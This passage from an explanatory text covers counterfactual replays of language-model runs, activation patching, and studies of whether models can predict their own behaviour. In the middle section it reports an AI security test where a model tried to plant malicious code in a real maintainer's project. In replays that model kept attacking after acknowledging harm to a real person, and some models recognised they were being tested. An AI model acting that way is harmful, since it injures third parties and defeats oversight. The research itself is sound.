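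Shah acknowledges that isolating a step's direct effect would require using the same random numbers in both versions, and that this is hard once their contexts diverge. A Gumbel-max replay can reuse the random numbers, subject to the alignment problems described earlier. On Beckers's account, however, the fresh draws would also answer the counterfactual question.

*ReplayRCA*, a benchmark by Canale and Soulis (2026), also uses fresh draws but compares them with a placebo. A model reads the record of an agent's failed run and proposes a different action at one step. The benchmark restores the agent's simulated office to its exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the agent continue from there five times. As the placebo, it does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates, so the model gets no credit for improvement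 that a restart alone would have brought.

On 62 failed runs, the best of 13 models raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 points, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. A high score shows that a particular action would often have made the run succeed. As Canale and Soulis point out, the failure may have begun at a different step. For example, an agent might misread a policy early on and still recover if it looked up the right figure just before paying a refund.

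### Replaying a security incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used similar methods to investigate a real incident. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026). In its reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

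Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked whether the model would have stopped given better evidence that the maintainer was real. When a long task fills a model's context, the software replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary from just before the model submitted the code, then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that the internet connection was real.

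They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, running the model 25 times with fresh noise for each. Another model invented the tools' responses, guided by the original record, so none of the tested model's actions reached the internet. They counted a run as continuing the attack if the model completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer. In separate runs from the same summaries, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

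After about four clarifications, the model usually said that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person, though Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

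These experiments measure averages over fresh noise, but the averages are so extreme that the noise hardly matters. In the simulation, every observed run with the 16 clarifications continued the attack, while 22 of 25 runs with the added instruction stopped. If the model always attacks without the instruction, an attacking run would have had an 88% chance of stopping with it, whatever the coupling. With 25 runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

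It is less certain that the figure applies to the incident itself. The original summary called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones in every condition, so even the version with no clarifications differed from the original. Mythos 5 also noticed contradictions between statements in an edited summary, so it was reacting to the editing as well as to the facts. And the original run got its responses from real websites.

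Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs of the original test. The replays began after the model had chosen its target and started to act, so they can't show whether the same clarifications would have kept it from choosing that target.

### When a model recognises a test

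In a replay with invented responses, the model may also behave differently because it detects that something is wrong. This can bias the result in either direction. The model may attack more readily if it infers that its surroundings are fake and nobody could get hurt, or behave better than usual if it infers that somebody is testing its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often. In 89% of runs on a broader set of 100 invented scenarios, its reasoning included a statement that the tool responses were fabricated. It still tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but we can't infer from this how often it would do so on the real internet. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its tools were simulated in only 9% of its replays of the incident, so that suspicion probably doesn't explain why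 it kept attacking.

In the same 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to reason that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

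Reading the model's reasoning only partly solves the problem. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers. Others may reflect something the model could have recognised during the run without writing it down.

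An exact replay gives the model no more signs that it is being tested than the original run did. An edit can add new signs, and so can every invented response it requires.

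## What does a correct answer about one run leave unexplained?

An operator who has saved everything a run depended on can change one word of the prompt, replay the run and read what the model would have written. But Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A replay changes particular tokens or activations, and anyone with the full record can calculate the result. Many of the claims that worry Joshi and colleagues are about concepts, such as the claim that a model would not have lied if its "honesty" had been higher. Before testing that claim with a replay, a researcher has to show which tokens or activations amount to honesty.

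But Joshi and colleagues also apply their argument to changes that involve no concept at all, and there it is too strong.

### Changing the activations in a recorded pass

In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and writes "Paris". The counterfactual question is what it would have written if its fifth-layer activations had been those it has when it reads "The Colosseum is in". Researchers make this change by activation patching, copying activations from one run into another. Joshi and colleagues say that patching performs only the second of Pearl's three steps. The first step would infer whatever else determined this particular pass through the network, and the third would recompute the output with those factors held fixed. They argue that both steps need a structural causal model, which patching doesn't provide.

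But the network's code and weights are a structural causal model. In the paper's notation, each layer is a fixed function of the one before it, so once we know the weights and the input, there is nothing left to infer in the first step. If the model samples its output, we also need the recorded noise, and the hardware has to repeat the arithmetic exactly. Under these conditions, patching a recorded pass answers the counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when the two coincide as a topic for research.

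In this example, we don't need to run the patched network. The later layers receive exactly what they would have received from the Colosseum prompt, so the model writes whatever it writes after that prompt, presumably "Rome". The same would be true if we had replaced the fourth layer or the sixth, so we learn nothing about where the network stores locations.

A more informative experiment would replace only part of a layer, such as the activations at one token. The researcher could then let all the later layers respond to the change, or freeze some of them at their recorded values to isolate one route through the network. Both versions have exact answers, but the answers can differ, so Joshi and colleagues are right that a counterfactual claim about activations is incomplete until it specifies what is held fixed.

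### Sufficient and necessary causes

Imagine a network with two danger detectors, A and B, that refuses a request whenever at least one of them is on.

| Recorded run | Edit | New result | Role of A in this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off, model answered | Switch A on | Refusal | Sufficient for refusal |
| Both on, model refused | Switch A off | Refusal | Not necessary |
| Only A on, model refused | Switch A off | Answer | Necessary |

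B would pass the same test as A, so even many results like the first row would not justify calling A "the refusal mechanism". Joshi and colleagues warn against this inference because patching shows only that a component is sufficient to shift the output on average, while "the mechanism" implies that it is also necessary and the only one. They recommend testing in both directions, as in the table.

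With the weights, a researcher can check whether a component was necessary in any one recorded pass by switching it off, but they have to define "off". The formula in the paper sets the component to zero, which may be a value it never takes in ordinary use. Copying in its value from a harmless prompt might give a different result.

Uniqueness is much harder to establish. In the second row, switching off either detector alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tested components one at a time would miss both. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test, and testing them all could still miss a refusal that depends on a group of three.

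### What would count as changing "honesty"?

Researchers can look for honesty inside a model by comparing its activations on honest and dishonest texts and finding a direction that separates them. Joshi and colleagues point out that the direction's label depends on which texts the researchers compared. If the honest texts were also more formal, the same direction separates formal from informal texts, and the data support both labels equally.

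If the researcher reduces activity along this direction in a recorded run and replays it, the result is exactly what the model would have written after that edit. It may not be what a less honest model would have written, because that depends on whether "honesty" is the right label for the direction. To justify the label, the researcher needs texts in which honesty and formality vary separately, such as blunt confessions and elegantly worded lies. This is roughly what "controlled supervision" seems to mean. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

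Changes to a prompt have the same problem. The question "Would the model have refused if the user had mentioned the safety poster?" doesn't specify how the user would have worded the mention. Perhaps "This is for a safety poster" lowers the probability of "Sorry" to 0.4, while "I'm designing a poster about kitchen hazards" lowers it only to 0.75. If the recorded number was u = 0.7 and "Sorry" comes first in the sampler's order, the first sentence leads to an answer and the second to a refusal. Both replays are correct. An investigator could collect many natural ways to mention the poster, replay the run with each, and report how many would have led to an answer.

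A question about the user's intent is even harder to answer, because the answer depends on what the same person would have typed if they had had a different purpose.

### One name and one flipped answer

A correct replay supports fewer conclusions than it may seem to, even when only one word changes. Suppose a model screens job applications and begins each reply with "Interview" or "Reject". For one application, the probability of "Interview" is 0.62 with the applicant's real name, Anna, and 0.55 with the name Peter. The sampler picks "Interview" whenever the random number u is below that probability. The recorded u was 0.58, so Anna got an interview, but the replay with the name Peter produces "Reject".

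We know that changing the name would have changed the answer in this run, but other edits might have changed it too. For example, deleting a comma might have brought the probability below 0.58.

For the same application with other noise, the name usually makes no difference. The answer flips only when u is between 0.55 and 0.62, which happens in 7% of runs. In 55% of runs the applicant gets an interview with either name, and in 38% neither name gets one. The flip also doesn't show how large the effect is, since a run with u = 0.58 would have flipped even if Peter's probability had been 0.01. If u had been 0.3, the answer wouldn't have flipped, and a careless investigator might have decided that the name didn't matter. Here the operator can read both probabilities from the network, but would have to estimate them from many reruns if the decision came at the end of a long reply.

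We can't infer from a correct answer about one run how the name affects other applications. It might have no effect on them, or the opposite effect. In the experiment by Eloundou and colleagues, just replacing "5" with "some" in a request removed the effect of the user's name.

The reason for the flip is also unknown. "Anna" and "Peter" suggest different genders, but one name may also be more common in the training data or take more tokens. If a reference letter in the application still praises Anna, the model may have reacted to the mismatch. Replacing "Anna" with another woman's name, or changing the name in the letter as well, can help separate these possibilities.

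Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that automates such investigations. An AI agent proposes edits to a prompt, and the model under study answers each version 30 times with fresh noise. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short function in 26 of 30 replies. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies made the mistake. The result of that edit alone could have had several explanations. But the mistake also appeared with "upper" and "lower", and not with "multiplier" and "offset", so the agent concluded that names suggesting a range had caused it.

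Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong, and they score predictions using only the measured effects of the edits. They also filter out cases where the output changes for no apparent reason, such as when a trivial edit changes a story's main character from Sarah to Anna. Some changes in output may have no reason that a person would find informative.

Looking inside the model didn't help much either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from Gemma and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. With the transcript alone, Opus had an 81.4% chance of ranking an edit that mattered above one that didn't. When it also had any of three tools that describe a model's activations, the chance was between 80.8% and 81.2%. The tools often detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a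 causal link between them.

### Two models that agree on every replay

Many replays can also fail to show why a model answers as it does. Suppose two models each screened the same 1,000 applications from women, and every applicant's e-mail address contained her first name. In each replay, researchers changed the name at the top to "Peter" but left the address alone. One model marks down men, and the other marks down applications in which the name and address don't match. If the penalty is the same size and the models share the same noise, they give identical answers in all 1,000 original runs and all 1,000 replays.

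Then a man called Peter applies, and his address begins with "peter". The first model marks him down and the second doesn't.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. Another 1,000 replays of the same kind would leave both hypotheses in the class, even if every replay were exact. If someone thought to change the address as well as the name, a single replay could rule out one of them.

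This is a practical problem for people who edit models. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone paraphrases the question. The weights determine how the model will respond to every paraphrase, but nobody can test all the paraphrases.

### Asking a model what would change its answer

Researchers would save a lot of work if the model could explain why it rejected Peter, or predict what it would do with the next application. They can check its explanation by changing the detail it gave as the reason and running the model again.

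A high score on such a check isn't always impressive. Of the runs in which Anna got an interview, only 11% (0.07 / 0.62) would have ended in rejection with the name Peter. A model that always replied "The name made no difference" would be right about the other 89% without using any information about how it works. Except at temperature zero, even a model with perfect information about how it works would make some mistakes, because it has no access to u.

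In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open-weight models on six datasets. Each model answered a question, then rewrote the question to change its own answer to a given target. The researchers gave the model the rewritten question in a fresh context and checked whether its answer matched the target. At temperature zero, it did so for 42% to 99% of rewritten film reviews, depending on the model, but for only 0% to 13% of rewritten school maths problems.

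In one maths example, a Llama model had to rewrite a problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26. The low maths scores probably reflect poor arithmetic as much as poor self-knowledge, since the researchers asked for answers without any working. When the earlier exchange stayed in the context, one Mistral model's score on these problems rose from 0% to 86%, perhaps because it could copy the target from there.

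The effect of model size is unclear from this study. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but in their figures the 70-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 8-billion one on all six datasets.

Even a successful rewrite may reveal little, because if a model turns a rave review into a savage one, almost any reader would change their verdict. Asking the model for the smallest change that would alter its answer is a better test of whether it knows what the answer depends on. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, designed tasks in which they could check exactly whether a model had found the smallest change. In one, seven models judged from a person's age and education whether their income was above $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers ran them all and found where each model's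 answer changed.

When the researchers asked for any change that would alter the answer, an average of 97% of the models' suggestions worked in the income task, but most were much larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, when OpenAI's o3 had to make a house seem worth more than $1.5 million, it suggested the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change instead, the average success rate in the income task fell to 36%, because the models usually changed too little. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time in any task.

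Mayne and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. They tested whether models could judge which of two changes was smaller, and o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 tests. To check whether the point at which the answer changed was unstable, they reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed suggestions failed with every wording. They also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of reasoning about house prices. The model compared the sizes of possible changes correctly but didn't check whether it would change its answer. Instructing it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

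A newer study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), had ten Llama and Qwen models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to change their own classifications. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The gain may come from better knowledge of what makes a review positive rather than from better self-knowledge. If so, the larger models' edits would probably work on other models too.

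Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the evidence for their original answers before editing it. The edits became smaller and focused more on the words that human annotators considered important, but they changed the model's answer less often. An explanation can therefore become more convincing to a reader while becoming less accurate about the model.

### Does a model know anything about itself that others don't?

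Researchers can also propose a change to the prompt themselves and ask the model whether it would alter the answer. Karvonen and colleagues did this with two Qwen models, using moral disputes from Reddit in which the user had added an opinion about who was in the wrong. They asked each model whether its verdict would change if the user had left the opinion out. The verdict would have changed in half the cases. Before any training, the model with 8 billion parameters always said yes and the one with 397 billion always said no.

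The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of measured effects of other prompt edits. The smaller model now recognised 82% of the cases in which the opinion had mattered and gave false alarms in 9% of the others. The larger one still recognised only 11% and gave no false alarms.

The training worked better on new edits of the kind the models had trained on, but it only brought them level with Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts without special training. To find out whether a model has private knowledge of itself, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, and then both on the same data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Earlier results with hints planted in the prompt are mixed. According to Karvonen and colleagues, *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) found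 no private knowledge, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Belinda Li and colleagues, 2026) did, with the same pair of models.

If most of what a model knows about itself is also available to others, an outside predictor could be just as useful. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a forecaster to read one run and predict how often reruns would reach the same final answer, and how much removing each part of the problem would reduce that chance.

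Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-knowledge more broadly in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often, across many situations, models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure or breaking a company's rules. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. The study covered nine evaluations and nine models, including three frontier models run both with and without reasoning.

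When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their behaviour (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted each model's behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The average of what the other models said about themselves was a slightly better predictor, at 0.35.

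The models differed from one another, especially in the tasks about following rules, and self-knowledge could have helped them predict those differences. Frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own. That fits the suspicion that the larger models in the film review study had more knowledge of reviews, but not of themselves.

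The one consistent effect of asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general was to lower the rates the models gave for harmful behaviours by about 15 percentage points. An investigator who asks a model whether it would have given another user the same dangerous advice should therefore expect an answer that is too reassuring.
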